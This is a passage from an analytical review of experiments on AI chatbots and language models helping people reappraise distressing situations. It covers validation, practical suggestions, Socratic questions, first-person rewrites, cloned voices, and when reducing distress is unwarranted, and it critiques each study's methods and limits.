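| Empathy | 124% | 57% | 102% |
| Expertise | 78% | 35% | 145% |
| Attachment | 77% | 28% | 69% |
| Objectivity | 37% (not significant) | 22% (not significant) | 40% |

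The shares in a column don't add up to 100 per cent because Li and Shih tested each perception separately and the perceptions overlap. The 145 per cent for expertise in the last column fits the worry that people may have trusted Emily Carter's career credentials as much as her humanity.

The mechanism is less well established than these figures suggest. Li and Shih assigned validation at random, but they couldn't assign the feeling of support, so b is only a correlation. A worker may remember the partner as kind and competent because their anger has just eased. All the answers also came from the same exit survey, and anyone who liked the conversation was likely to rate everything high. The shares are smaller for anger, which concerns the incident and not the partner, as one would expect if general liking inflated the other shares.

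Surprisingly, the study did not include participants' reports of whether they now saw the incident differently. Validation might have helped them accept GPT-4o's interpretation, or it might have calmed them while they ignored it.

### Practical steps

The Manchester and Durham team came to a different conclusion about validation. According to the University of Manchester, adding or removing a validating sentence, such as "I totally understand why you feel sad", made no difference to how helpful the messages were. The messages came from human writers and three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The situations were invented, such as missing a promotion or coming home to an untidy shared house, and the researchers didn't say who had written each message.

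A specific suggestion that the person could carry out did help, whether a human or a model had written the message. The team's preprint, *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, tested validation with 196 people and practical suggestions with 188. It concludes that such suggestions were a key reason the models' messages had improved people's emotions more than the human ones.

This is better evidence for practical steps than the ratings from Mental Health America's visitors, because the researchers put the suggestions in deliberately.

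"Actionable" is a broad label that, according to the press release, includes breathing techniques, practical next steps and step-by-step reframing. A breathing exercise can calm someone without changing how they interpret their situation, whereas step-by-step reframing is reappraisal in the form of instructions. The result may therefore mean that a reappraisal works better when the message explains how to do it, and it doesn't show that advice works better than reappraisal.

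Unlike sympathy, a suggestion is something the person can test. If Ines asks the head teacher for ten minutes before class, she will learn something about how serious the complaint is, and she may come to see it as more or less serious than she thought. Someone who follows a breathing exercise learns only whether it calms them.

Sarah Walker, one of the researchers at Durham, points out that a friend who suggests a walk may also come along, while a model's involvement ends with the suggestion. The experiments score only the message, so any help that follows doesn't affect the rating.

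An earlier version of *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* describes the validation result a little differently, reporting that people who perceived a message as supportive improved more but that validation itself did not predict improvement. Similarly, in Li and Shih's mediation analysis, felt support went together with success. The two teams disagree only about whether a validating sentence makes people feel supported. A good practical suggestion might also do so, because it shows that the writer has thought about the problem.

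### Sympathy, questions, or both

A third experiment, reported in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2026), measured belief as well as emotion. The researchers collected data in March 2026 from 389 Chinese-reading adults, most of them students aged 18 to 25. Each participant read an invented situation and a negative thought about it. In one situation, a friend hasn't answered a message for longer than expected, and the thought is that the friend may not care or may be rejecting them.

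Participants rated how far they would believe the thought and how bad they would feel. Then they read one of four texts and gave the same ratings again:

- Neutral: general remarks such as "Stressful thoughts can be reviewed after the event."
- Empathetic: validation such as "It is understandable to feel upset after a setback", with no strong challenge to the thought.
- Socratic: questions about what supports the thought, what else could explain the event, and which parts are fact and which are inference.
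- Combined: validation followed by questions about evidence and a balanced interpretation.

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, drafted the texts, and the researchers selected and edited them. They did not record the exact model version. All participants learned that an AI had drafted the text and researchers had finalised it.

Finally, participants wrote a balanced alternative thought of their own. Two coders who didn't know which text each person had read scored each thought from 0 to 3. "Maybe it is not that bad" would get 1, and "My friend may just be busy" would get 2. A score of 3 required the writer to separate facts from inferences, offer another explanation and reach a balanced conclusion.

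| Text | Drop in belief | Drop in negative emotion | Quality of own reframe (0–3) | Acceptance of the text | Feeling pressured by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.40 | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Empathetic | 0.58 | 0.74 | 1.80 | 5.38 | 2.67 |
| Socratic | 0.77 | 0.51 | 2.02 | 4.80 | 3.41 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.34 | 5.55 | 2.84 |

All columns except reframe quality use seven-point scales. "Acceptance" means finding the text useful and worth considering. The last column combines ratings of feeling pressured, preached at, disrespected and challenged too much.

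Sympathy relieved negative emotion more than questions did, while questions did more to weaken the belief and improve people's own reframes. Combining sympathy and questions produced the best average on all three measures. After Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the combination's advantage over sympathy alone on emotion (0.83 against 0.74) was not significant, but its other differences from sympathy alone and questions alone were. After adjustment for earlier ratings and several personal traits, the combination lowered belief by 0.24 points more than questions alone and by 0.42 more than sympathy alone.

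Participants who read the Socratic and combined texts got higher reframe scores for much the same reason that Zhan and colleagues' guided models got higher alignment scores. They had read instructions to separate fact from inference and look for another explanation, and coders gave them higher scores for doing so a minute later. The result is still useful, since participants had to apply the instructions in their own words, but it doesn't show that they would think of these questions unprompted the next time a friend failed to reply.

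The effects look suspiciously large relative to the variation among readers. Acceptance differed by 1.9 points between the neutral and combined texts, more than four times the standard deviation among people who read the same text (about 0.4 points). Ratings from strangers on the internet usually vary much more. In Li and Shih's study, even negative emotion averaged over several questions had a standard deviation above 1. The neutral text was also bland, which made the others look good by comparison. The order of the four texts is plausible, but the differences need replicating before anyone relies on their size.

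### Why the results on validation differ

| | Li and Shih | Manchester and Durham | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | Participant's own | Invented | Invented |
| Stated source | AI or human, at random | Not stated | AI, edited by researchers |
| Validation added to | A conversation of reappraisal | A comforting message | Questions about evidence, or given alone |
| Result of adding it | Small benefit | No difference found | Clear benefit |

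Sample size is the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement. If each of the 196 people in the Manchester and Durham test of validation saw one version, and half of the versions contained validation, the test had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect as small as Li and Shih's. Its failure to find a difference would then be compatible with a small benefit. On the same assumptions, the other test, with 188 people, could have detected only an effect of about d = 0.3 or more. Practical steps may therefore matter more than validation, although small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

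Differences in what the studies measured explain some more of the conflict. Li and Shih found a benefit for rated success and for anger about the incident, but not for negative emotion in general. Their result for AI-labelled replies therefore agrees with the null result from Manchester and Durham on general mood. Liu and colleagues measured negative emotion as anxiety, sadness, tension and self-blame in response to the situation itself. A reply about one event is more likely to affect feelings about that event than overall mood.

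The Manchester and Durham study and Liu and colleagues both used invented situations. Validation might work less well in these, because "of course you're upset" means little to a reader who isn't. That could explain the Manchester and Durham result, but not why Liu and colleagues found the largest benefit of the three studies.

Labelling doesn't explain much of validation's effect either. If validation mainly helped people overcome their distrust of machines, it should have had a far larger effect when the partner was labelled as an AI. In Li and Shih's study, it added 0.37 points with the AI label and 0.27 with the human label, a difference well within the margin of error. The University of Manchester reports that many participants correctly guessed which messages came from an AI, and that in the studies where those messages had an advantage, guessing correctly didn't reduce the benefit.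 But guessing is a weaker cue than being told, and people who guess correctly may differ from those who don't.

The rest of the message may matter more. A comforting message already shows goodwill, so another sympathetic sentence adds little. Questions about evidence can feel like an accusation. In Liu and colleagues' study, these questions made people feel the most pressured (3.41), and the text that put validation first lowered this to 2.84. Similarly, if a chatbot suggests that an infuriating colleague may have troubles at home, an employee could feel that it has taken the colleague's side unless it first says the anger is understandable. Validation may therefore help most when the rest of the message asks the person to reconsider something.

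The person's emotion could matter too. Shu (2021) found that how helpful people in distress judged different kinds of support to be depended on which emotion they felt. Li and Shih studied only anger, and the other two teams used a mixture of situations. An experiment could test this by giving the same validating sentence to people who are angry, frightened or sad about a situation of their own.

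### Clearer thinking or easier acceptance

If validation makes people more willing to reconsider, it could do so by helping them think or by making them more receptive to whatever interpretation comes next.

There is a good case that comforting someone helps a reappraisal work. Li and Shih cite research in which angry people were less likely to take another person's point of view, so a sentence that calms someone may also help them consider explanations they had dismissed. Feeling accepted can also lead people to share more about their situation. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a 20-year-old man grieving for his father said that ChatGPT's apparent care "led me to open up more". Those details can help the model write a reappraisal that fits the situation better, and describing the situation may help the person see it more clearly.

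Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their reframe scores. People who read validation before the Socratic questions wrote better alternative thoughts than people who read the questions alone, as rated by coders who didn't know which text each person had read. The combined text was about as long as the Socratic one, so it probably achieved this with fewer questions. But it also offered a balanced interpretation, which may have given people something to copy, and Liu and colleagues didn't test the parts in reverse order. The benefit may therefore come from the mixture rather than from putting validation first.

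Other results fit the second possibility. In the same experiment, a text that offered only sympathy lowered belief in the negative thought by 0.31 points more than the neutral text did, after adjustment. The sympathetic text was not supposed to test the evidence for the thought, so it gave readers little reason to think the friend was less likely to be rejecting them. Perhaps it calmed readers, who then looked at the situation again and noticed how little they knew. Or perhaps readers gave the answer they thought was expected after reading a kind text.

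Li and Shih's participants saw the validating chatbot as more expert, even though its reappraisal instructions were the same. Li and Shih welcome this, because validation added warmth without making the chatbot seem less objective. The result also means that sympathy can make an interpretation seem more authoritative without making it better supported.

People can feel pressured even by a good question, but the feeling also warns them that someone is trying to change their mind. Validation reduced this feeling, while the combined text changed beliefs more than any other. A weaker warning makes it easier for people to accept a sound interpretation, but it also leaves them less protected against a false one.

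None of the three experiments can separate these possibilities, because none varied the quality of the new interpretation. The negative thoughts in Liu and colleagues' study were all overstatements or guesses, so doubting them was always reasonable. The researchers also gave a score of 0 to anyone who repeated the original thought, even after carefully weighing the evidence.

A better test would give people both sound reframes and ones that contradict the facts of their situation, with or without a validating sentence first. Suppose that without validation people accept 60 per cent of the sound reframes and 40 per cent of the unsound ones. If validation raises these figures to 75 and 55, it has made people more receptive but no better at telling sound from unsound, since the gap is still 20 points. If the figures become 75 and 35, validation has helped people judge the reframes. Ratings of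 helpfulness could rise in both cases.

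## Whose interpretation it becomes

People can accept a reframe and feel better while still seeing it as somebody else's opinion. Helpfulness ratings don't measure this, so a few researchers have asked people whether a reframe represents them, or have built tools that leave more of the thinking to the person. The three main studies all used GPT-4o and had participants describe their own situations.

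### A journal entry rewritten by GPT-4o

*Rewriting the Self* recruited 28 people aged 18 to 34 in the summer of 2024. All but one were graduate students, and none reported a current mental health diagnosis. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes writing a journal entry about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote the entry, keeping it in the first person, so participants read a new account of their experience as if they had written it themselves.

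Participants saw only the finished text. To produce it, the program took GPT-4o through a series of hidden steps modelled on a therapy exercise:

1. List the main thoughts and feelings in the entry.
2. Identify any distorted thinking, such as catastrophizing.
3. Ask questions that test whether the thoughts are accurate.
4. Replace negative or distorted thoughts with more balanced ones.
5. Acknowledge the feelings.
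6. Identify the writer's values and suggest ways to act on them.
7. Rewrite the entry to include all this, keeping the writer's style but making the text "more positive, motivating".

The prompts contain a worked example about someone who sees no meaning in their research. At the third step, the model generates a question about whether the research really has no meaning or the situation just "feels particularly challenging" at the moment. In the final version, the person can seek "meaningful experiences and connections in my daily life" while pursuing their professional goals.

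The question at the third step is a good one, and an honest answer might be that the research is pointless. But GPT-4o generates both the question and the answer, and the person reads only the final version. In the worked example, that version omits the doubt about the research, so a reader might not notice that the question had been raised and settled.

Participants answered the same questions after writing their entry and again after reading GPT-4o's version.

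| Measure | Average change | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion (1–5) | −0.61 | 60.7% lower |
| Positive emotion (1–5) | +0.05 | 32.1% higher, 28.6% lower |
| Intensity of the emotion (ten-point scale) | −1.39 | 75.0% lower |
| Text represents "my current self" (1–5) | −1.29 | 67.9% lower |
| Text represents "my aspired self" (1–5) | +0.61 | 53.6% higher |
| "I identify this text as my own writing" (1–5) | −1.93 | 78.6% lower |

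The study had no comparison group, and the researchers report averages and percentages without significance tests. Some of the drop in negative emotion could be ordinary recovery, because participants gave their first ratings right after dwelling on something upsetting for ten minutes or more.

### What the loss of ownership means

The ownership score fell by almost half the length of the scale, but the item measured whether participants identified the text as their own writing. GPT-4o had written it, so a low score is accurate. More surprisingly, about one in five participants reported no drop. A comparison group whose entries GPT-4o had polished without reinterpreting would show how much of the drop comes from the rewriting alone.

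People can also make an interpretation their own that someone else worded. Andy, who blamed himself for his breakup, does this if he comes to agree with Carol that a relationship takes effort from two people. The survey didn't ask about this kind of ownership, which would need a statement such as "This is how I see the situation now."

The question about the current self comes closer to measuring whether participants adopted the reframe. Some drop was likely here too, because a reframe should differ from what the person thought when they wrote the entry. But if the reframe had convinced them, it would represent what they now think. The average drop of 1.29 points suggests that many participants had not adopted the reframe by the time they finished reading it, although an unfamiliar writing style could also have lowered the score.

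Yet most of them felt less negative emotion, so some of the relief probably didn't depend on adopting the account. Some participants said that seeing their feelings restated was comforting in itself. Distance might also have helped. One participant complained that reading the new version was like "watching myself act in a TV drama", but looking at one's own troubles as an observer would is also the reappraisal tactic that Denny and colleagues call distancing. If the rewriting works partly through distancing, a text could bring relief because it feels less like one's own.

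The higher scores for the aspired self suggest that GPT-4o had found what participants hoped to become, but its sentences were often very general. One rewritten entry contained the line "I value accountability and want to own up to my responsibilities", which describes the aspirations of nearly everyone. The researchers could have tested whether GPT-4o had captured anything personal by showing participants lines from other people's rewritten entries and asking how well those fitted their aspired selves.

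### Edits, and the question of who is speaking

After the survey, participants went through the text aloud, highlighting what helped, striking out what didn't and changing the wording. Their edits show more precisely where the new account didn't fit.

In one entry, GPT-4o wrote that the participant would "commit" to embracing their identity and values. The participant softened the wording, explaining that committing is hard and that they couldn't say it out loud with confidence. Another participant corrected an account of a five-hour meeting because the model had misinterpreted some of what they wrote. A third found the suggestion to break tasks into smaller goals too much like the advice people always give.

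One woman objected that GPT-4o had turned her account of worry and setbacks into a story with a happy ending. The events may have been the same in both versions, but she wanted to record the worry she had carried "right up to the very last moment", and she said the rewrite had smoothed over "all the jagged parts".

These are good examples of people using their own judgement, but the researchers had asked them to go through the text and explain each change during a video call of about an hour. Someone using an app alone might just read the text and close the app. Participants also rated the text before they edited it, so the study can't show whether editing restores any of the lost ownership.

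From the interviews, the researchers identified three ways in which participants thought of the AI:

- **A mirror.** The text seemed to reflect what they already thought. One man felt reassured that his thoughts "are not stupid, they are solid".
- **Another self.** The text seemed to come from a more positive version of them, which some found inspiring. Others felt that it demanded too much, such as a participant who said that the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker".
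- **An outside adviser.** Some participants judged the text as they would judge a friend's or a stranger's advice. One of them dismissed positive feedback from an AI "because it doesn't think".

The researchers suggest that the role depended on how closely the text resembled the person's own view, with the mirror closest and the adviser furthest. This explanation is plausible but awkward for reappraisal, because a text feels most like a person's own when it repeats what they already think, and a reframe is meant to offer something else. The researchers therefore recommend that a tool designed as a mirror focus on acknowledging and organising the person's thoughts instead of transforming them.

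One person could also take more than one role, and reactions seem to have varied from sentence to sentence. One participant felt heard and marvelled at the word "often" in the rewritten text, because it described their experience more accurately than an absolute statement would have. The same person complained elsewhere that GPT-4o was "putting words in my mouth".

Much of the disagreement was about writing reappraisals in the first person. An international student who had felt judged by mental health professionals liked it because it was "more like I'm hearing my own thoughts". Another participant asked, "Why are you trying to be me?", and didn't want to be given tasks in her own voice. Several said they would accept a new perspective more readily from a voice that addressed them as "you".

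A reader can decline a suggestion like "You could work on your time management". But in one entry GPT-4o wrote "I am committed to improving my time management skills", which states a decision the reader hasn't made. To reject it, the reader has to contradict a sentence in their own diary. The first person can therefore make a reframe feel more like the reader's own and also make it harder to reject.

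It isn't always clear whether a participant gained an insight or merely took over the model's wording. One woman had been struggling with a past relationship, and GPT-4o's version used the word "beneficial" to describe it. She said the word helped her reflect because she had never thought of the relationship that way. It could have reminded her of good things she had overlooked or led her to a kinder view of the relationship than it deserved, and only she could judge later which it had done. In contrast, a student who received the suggestion to explore side projects remembered that he had done this as an undergraduate and been much happier. He had his own evidence for the suggestion, from a part of his life that GPT-4o had no information about.

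### Eleven questions and no answers

The questioning chatbot that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested on 100 employees avoids the problem of authorship because people have to write the reframe themselves. It takes a person's thought through much the same sequence as the tool that rewrote diaries, but it shows the person the questions and leaves them to write the answers.

The first seven questions establish how the employee sees the problem. In the first six, the employee describes the situation, what is most troubling about it, what they are thinking, which thought is the worst, what they feel when thinking it, and what they do or avoid as a result. In the seventh, they sum up this chain as a trigger, a thought, a feeling and a behaviour. Therapists use similar written records to show people how a thought leads to a feeling. The questions about reappraisal come last because the researchers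 think people find it hard to reconsider a thought before laying out what follows from it.

The eighth question is whether the trigger justifies the intensity of the employee's thoughts and feelings. The questions about challenges, opportunities and future reactions come after it.

GPT-4o acknowledged each answer and asked for more detail when one was vague. The researchers also had it check every reply against the theme of the current question, because models tend to drift off topic in long conversations. Employees wrote about 280 words each and took 23 minutes on average.

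Besides stress, which fell slightly, the researchers measured perceived demand (how demanding the problem felt) and perceived resources (how well the employee felt able to cope), each with a single five-point rating. Perceived demand fell by 0.12 points and perceived resources rose by 0.17, but neither change was statistically significant. The margin of error on each is about 0.16 points, so small real changes are possible.

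Demand and resources are appraisals, so a successful reappraisal should change at least one of them. The results could mean that the employees calmed down but still judged their problem much as before, or that a single question is too crude to detect a modest change in their judgment.

One other measure did improve significantly. It consists of eight statements about whether stress is harmful or useful, such as "Experiencing this stress facilitates my learning and growth". The total rose from 20.71 to 22.41. But the employees had just spent several minutes describing their problem as a challenge and an opportunity because the chatbot asked them to. They may have agreed that stress helps people grow simply to be consistent.

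The analysis of the conversations has a similar problem. The last third of the employees' messages showed less stress or negativity than the first third on three automated measures, which the researchers see as further support for the reported drop in stress. But employees answer questions about their most troubling thought early on and about opportunities later, so their messages would have become more cheerful even if nobody felt any better.

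### How a question can lead

The questions about challenges and opportunities presuppose a positive answer. An employee can disagree at the eighth question by replying that the trigger fully justifies the distress. But the order of the questions is fixed, so that employee then gets the same question about challenges as everyone else.

Some employees noticed what the questions assumed. One complained that the chatbot treated everyone involved as "reasonable, collaborative", although the other team in the dispute had already shown they were neither. Another felt the need to "double down" and explain that the situation was not that easy.

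The answers give some idea of how far people followed the chatbot's lead. One employee said afterwards that they now saw the situation "more as a challenge than a frustration", which is close to the chatbot's wording. Another, who arrived overwhelmed and without support from colleagues, replied to a question about challenges and threats that "maybe I need to consider I am burnt out on the role". This is much better evidence of independent judgement, because the question invited a more optimistic view of the job and nothing in it suggested that the job itself might be the problem.

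Researchers could look for such departures by counting how often people's answers reuse the terms of the question and how often they introduce something else. They could also vary the question. Asking "Is this a threat, a challenge or something else, and what makes you think so?" would still prompt people to reconsider without telling them what to conclude. If people then came to see fewer of their problems as challenges, the difference would show how much of the original result came from the wording.

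The researchers reached the employees through their own affiliation with the company, and the stressors were problems at work. An employer has an interest in workers seeing a heavy workload as an opportunity. Nothing suggests that the company misused the chatbot, and the researchers point out that stress may involve several people, so reappraisal by one of them isn't always the right response. But when the organisation that causes the stress also supplies the questions, it is especially important that the questions let employees conclude that the organisation should change.

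### An ideal self with a cloned voice

A third approach makes the reframe sound like the person's own thought. Fang, Chua and colleagues (2024) played participants GPT-4o's words in a copy of their own voice, in *Leveraging AI-Generated Emotional Self-Voice to Nudge People towards their Ideal Selves*. The data probably come from mid-2024, since the paper first appeared that September.

The 60 participants described a goal they had failed to achieve and a habit they were struggling to establish. For each, they wrote down five adjectives for how their ideal self would face the situation. They then did one of three things:

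- The imagination group simply imagined what their ideal self would say to them.
- The text group read a message that GPT-4o had written as the ideal self.
- The voice group read a message of this kind and also heard it in their cloned voice, which the program made from a recording of about a minute.

All three groups improved. Participants generally felt more positive afterwards and reported more resilience after the failure and more confidence and motivation about the habit. Commitment to the habit also rose, but not significantly. The voice group didn't consistently do better than the others, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how vivid, similar or likeable they found their ideal self.

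The imagination group received no reframe from GPT-4o, so its improvement shows that people can get some benefit from this exercise without one. But with 20 people per group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences (about d = 0.9), so it can't show that they benefit just as much. Participants also found the cloned voices only moderately convincing, rating them 2.90 out of 5 for similarity to the real voice and 3.05 for naturalness, so a better copy might have more effect.

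People responded to the sense of hearing themselves. One woman in the voice group liked how articulate "'I' was", and in the same sentence referred to what "'she' said". A participant who had only read the text thought it was something they "would actually think". First-person wording seems to create some of this feeling without any audio.

After the exercise, participants again explained why they had failed to reach their goal, and the results were less welcome. All three groups mostly named causes within themselves, but the voice group placed more emphasis on personal shortcomings, such as "mindset and lack of commitment". The text and imagination groups more often mentioned circumstances, such as unexpected delays. For the habit, both groups that received GPT-4o's messages tended to attribute the difficulty to themselves, while the imagination group cited causes such as other responsibilities.

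This shift in responsibility could help or harm. People who believe the obstacle is their own attitude may feel they can do something about it, and some participants said so. But if the real obstacle was a second job or an illness, they have taken on blame they don't deserve. A message from an ideal self may encourage this, because it describes the person's character and little of their circumstances. The evidence is thin, though, because it rests on the researchers' reading of short answers from small groups. The groups may also have differed in their explanations before they heard or read anything.

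Participants in the text and voice groups could adjust the message up to three times with two sliders, one for positivity and one for emotional expressiveness. On average they asked for more of both, but their settings varied widely. The sliders gave them a real choice, but only of tone, like the choice among versions on Mental Health America's website. They could not adjust whether the message treated the failure as their fault or the goal as worth pursuing. The five adjectives gave participants more influence over the content because they described the self that GPT-4o was to imitate, but the instructions already specified that this self would "reframe the situation and be resilient".

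Fang and colleagues warn that a cloned voice could make people easier to manipulate, because it is so personal and draws on their wish to improve themselves. They cautioned participants against acting on the messages without thinking. The results don't show that the voice is especially persuasive, but the researchers tested it only once and with well-meant messages.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026) later used a similar method to encourage exercise in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off*. They gave ten people motivational messages in their own cloned voices, based on how they were doing that day. After a week, the messages had not significantly changed their fitness performance, while a group that watched videos of their own face on a fitter person's body had improved. Ten people are too few to rule out a benefit from the voice, and the study was about exercise rather than distress, but the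 result is a reason not to assume that a message in one's own voice changes behavior.

### Thinking of a reappraisal or being given one

Psychologists studied reappraisals supplied by other people long before language models existed. Gross (1998) describes a 1964 experiment in which Lazarus and Alfert showed students a film of a circumcision ritual. Some students heard a soundtrack that played down the distressing content by denying that the procedure was painful. The students didn't think of this interpretation themselves, and it was almost certainly false. Gross counts the series of studies that included this experiment among the first evidence that regulating emotion has measurable benefits.

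Whether it matters who thinks of a reappraisal depends on where the benefit comes from. In *What Parts of Reappraisal Make Us Feel Better*, Waugh, Vlasenko and McRae (2022) separate generating a reappraisal from implementing it, which means applying the new interpretation to the situation. A language model can generate a reappraisal, but only the person can implement it. If most of the relief comes from implementing, a supplied reframe could work as well as one the person thought of, and would help most when someone is too upset to think of any. If searching for an alternative is what helps, a tool that supplies one removes that benefit.

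It is difficult to compare fairly the reappraisals people think up themselves with those they are given. Rabinak and colleagues compared them in 38 participants, measuring reported emotion and brain activity. In one condition, participants thought up their own reappraisals of images, and in the other they read a negative or neutral description before each image appeared. But someone who reads a neutral description first may never form the distressing interpretation, so there is nothing to reappraise. A person who turns to a chatbot has usually held the distressing view for hours or days.

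For language models, the closest comparison is still Sharma's eight-week trial, where people who got AI suggestions did not feel detectably better than people who wrote their reframes unaided. This is consistent with the improvement in Fang and colleagues' imagination group, and it suggests that many people can come up with a usable reappraisal when prompted.

People may also be less careful with supplied reappraisals than their edits to GPT-4o's diary entries suggest. Simply Psychology's research summary *Why do people choose to use emotional reappraisal* reports that making supplied reappraisals more or less plausible had only a limited impact. The participants were mostly university students, and a summary is weaker evidence than the study itself. If the finding holds for people's own troubles, they could accept a comforting reappraisal whether or not it fits the facts.

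None of these studies separates who words a reframe from who chooses its direction. An experiment could have some participants choose the direction and a model write the text, while others write the text in a direction the model chose. Participants could then say how far the reframe reflects their own view, on the day and again a month later. If the second group felt more ownership simply because they had typed the words, asking people to write their own reframes would be an effective way to steer them without their noticing.

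## When the distress is warranted

In nearly all the experiments so far, a drop in distress counts as an improvement. That makes sense for a student who fails one exam and decides she is stupid, because her distress rests on a mistake. But a nurse who dreads her night shifts because the ward has too few staff has understood her situation correctly, and her dread may lead her to complain. If a reframe removes the dread, she may sleep better while the ward stays as dangerous as before.

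Most of the evidence on this problem comes from people who reappraised their own situations.

### Stress that a person could do something about

In *A Person-by-Situation Approach to Emotion Regulation*, Troy, Shallcross and Mauss (2013) proposed that reappraisal helps people when they can't change what is stressing them and harms them when they can. They measured how good 170 people were at reappraising, how severe and how controllable their recent stress had been, and how depressed they were. Among people with uncontrollable stress, the better reappraisers were less depressed, but among those with controllable stress, they were more depressed.

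The favoured explanation is that reappraisal helps people when they can't change their situation, but can keep them from acting when they can. A worker can't undo the closure of her factory, so skill at managing her reaction helps her. A woman whose flatmate never pays his share of the rent could confront him, but if she is good at talking herself out of her annoyance, she loses the motivation to do it and keeps covering his share.

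But the researchers measured skill and depression without changing either, so the result is a correlation. It also concerns ability, and someone who reappraises well in a laboratory may seldom do so at home. The researchers later published a *Corrigendum*, so anyone who needs the paper's exact figures should check them against it.

Haines, Gleeson and colleagues, in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, looked at what people actually do. In 2015 they had 74 adults aged 18 to 32 answer a short survey on their phones about ten times a day for a week. Each survey asked how far they had looked at things differently since the last one, and how far they had been in control of what happened, both from 0 to 100. For each person, the researchers then estimated

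$$R_t = \pi_0 + \pi_1 C_t + \pi_2 t + \pi_3 R_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here R is how much the person reappraised at survey t, C is how much control they had compared with their own average, and e is what the model leaves unexplained. The terms with π₂ and π₃ remove any trend over the week and carry-over from the previous survey. The main coefficient, π₁, is negative for someone who reappraises more when they have less control, which is the pattern Troy, Shallcross and Mauss would recommend.

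The average π₁ was almost zero (−0.005), so the typical participant didn't match reappraisal to control. Those who did scored lower on depression, anxiety, stress and neuroticism. The results for social anxiety and self-esteem followed the same pattern, but were not significant. How much participants reappraised overall was unrelated to any of the six measures.

That supports the theory, but the differences in behaviour were tiny. People with high depression scores reappraised about 1 point more on the 100-point scale when their control rose by one standard deviation, and people with low scores about 1.3 points less. A person's reappraisal usually varied by about 18 points from one survey to the next, so a difference this small seems unlikely to affect anyone's mood much. Participants had also filled in the depression questionnaire before the week began, so poor mood may have shaped how they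 reappraised. The survey asked about control over everything that had happened, even in hours when nothing upsetting had occurred.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Keeping Emotions in Check May Not Always Benefit Psychological Health*, Troy suggested that problem-solving and seeking support might work better than reappraisal when people have control. The evidence for this half of the theory is mixed. Troy, Willroth and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Psychological Resilience* that people who tackle the problem itself report more symptoms when adversity is uncontrollable than when it is controllable. But *Coping Flexibility*, which compared the same people across different stressors, found no link between depressed mood and how well their problem-solving matched the control they had.

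All these people were regulating their own emotions. The closest evidence on help from others comes from Shu, who recruited some people online to describe events that made them anxious or sad, and others to write them helpful replies. Shu predicted that anxious people would gain more from help in changing their situation, because the threat may still be avoidable. Sad people have lost something they can't get back, so Shu expected them to gain more from help with their interpretation and feelings. The results of the first experiment, which compared advice with emotional support, matched these predictions.

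### The man with the visa

GPT-4o got this wrong for P12, a participant in *Rewriting the Self* who had written about his visa status, which prevented him from visiting his family. Its version of his journal entry included the line "I can find ways to stay connected and supported", which P12 called "empty talk". He said the rewrite also made him feel inadequate because "It expects me to have steps I can take, but I really can't."

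P12 was a good candidate for reappraisal under the theory of controllability, since he couldn't change the visa rules. But GPT-4o gave him something closer to advice, as though he had a problem to work on. He can presumably phone home, so the line isn't false, but it ignores what he had lost and implies that he hasn't tried hard enough to replace it.

P12 also said it would have comforted him to hear that he had already done very well and had tried his best. This is a reinterpretation too, because it presents the problem as one that nobody in his position could fix rather than one he failed to fix, without requiring him to do more.

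*Rewriting the Self* concludes that such tools need more context. They often do, but P12 had written about the visa, so GPT-4o seems to have had the most important fact and not used it. His case also limits the finding from Manchester and Durham that practical suggestions make messages more helpful, because the situations studied there included ones people could act on, such as an untidy shared house.

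### What the unpleasant feeling was doing

In *Reappraisal Reconsidered*, Ford and Troy (2019) distinguish two drawbacks of reappraisal. The first is that people often fail at it. In one diary study, nearly half of those who tried to reappraise the most stressful event of their day rated their success below the middle of the scale. The second is that people who succeed may get rid of a feeling that was useful.

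Some evidence for this second cost comes from games with money. In one, a player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. People who reappraised to reduce their anger accepted more unfair offers. Ford and Troy think this probably makes them easier to exploit, though a player who accepts two euros out of ten still gets two euros more than one who refuses. Anger helps when the players will meet again, because refusing can lead the other player to make a better offer next time. Similarly, people who reappraised their fear in a risk-taking game made riskier choices, which is harmful only if their fear matched the actual odds.

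In the review's most serious example, people who play down a partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship. A reframe could easily encourage this, since the most common technique in the human-written replies in Herderich and colleagues' study was to find a kinder explanation for what someone else had done. Thinking "He must be under a lot of pressure" is generous when an intrusive father is the problem, but it is dangerous if a partner has started breaking things.

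Political anger raises the same problem. Ford, Feinberg and colleagues studied people who used reappraisal to manage negative emotion after the 2016 US presidential election. Citing that research, Ford and Troy write that reappraisal can reduce people's motivation to act on behalf of their group, which makes collective action less likely. For example, someone who tells herself that presidents matter less than people think may feel better but skip a protest march she would otherwise have joined.

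Whether that is a loss depends on what the anger would have led to. *Emotion Regulation and Attitudes Toward Conflict in Colombia* trained people to reappraise before they saw a presentation about violence by the FARC guerrillas. The training lowered their negative emotions and raised their support for conciliatory statements. Both effects were moderate, and an earlier study of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict had found much the same. Reappraisal seems to make people less inclined to fight in all these settings. Many readers will welcome this in Colombia but regret it among people protesting against a policy they think unjust, because those readers view the two causes differently.

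### Anger that fits

A 2011 study by Perez and Soto, described by Ford and Troy, doesn't fit the theory of controllability. Among Latino people in the United States and Puerto Rico, reappraising more often was associated with fewer symptoms of depression in those who faced little racial oppression, but with more symptoms in those who faced a lot. Under the theory, reappraisal should have helped the second group, because one person can do little to control racism.

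Ford and Troy notice the contradiction and offer two explanations, both untested when they wrote. Oppression may leave a person few other believable ways to see what is happening, so the search for one becomes brooding. Or reappraisal may work but still feel like a betrayal. People sometimes want to feel angry at injustice because the anger expresses what they value, so someone who has talked herself out of it may feel bad about the relief.

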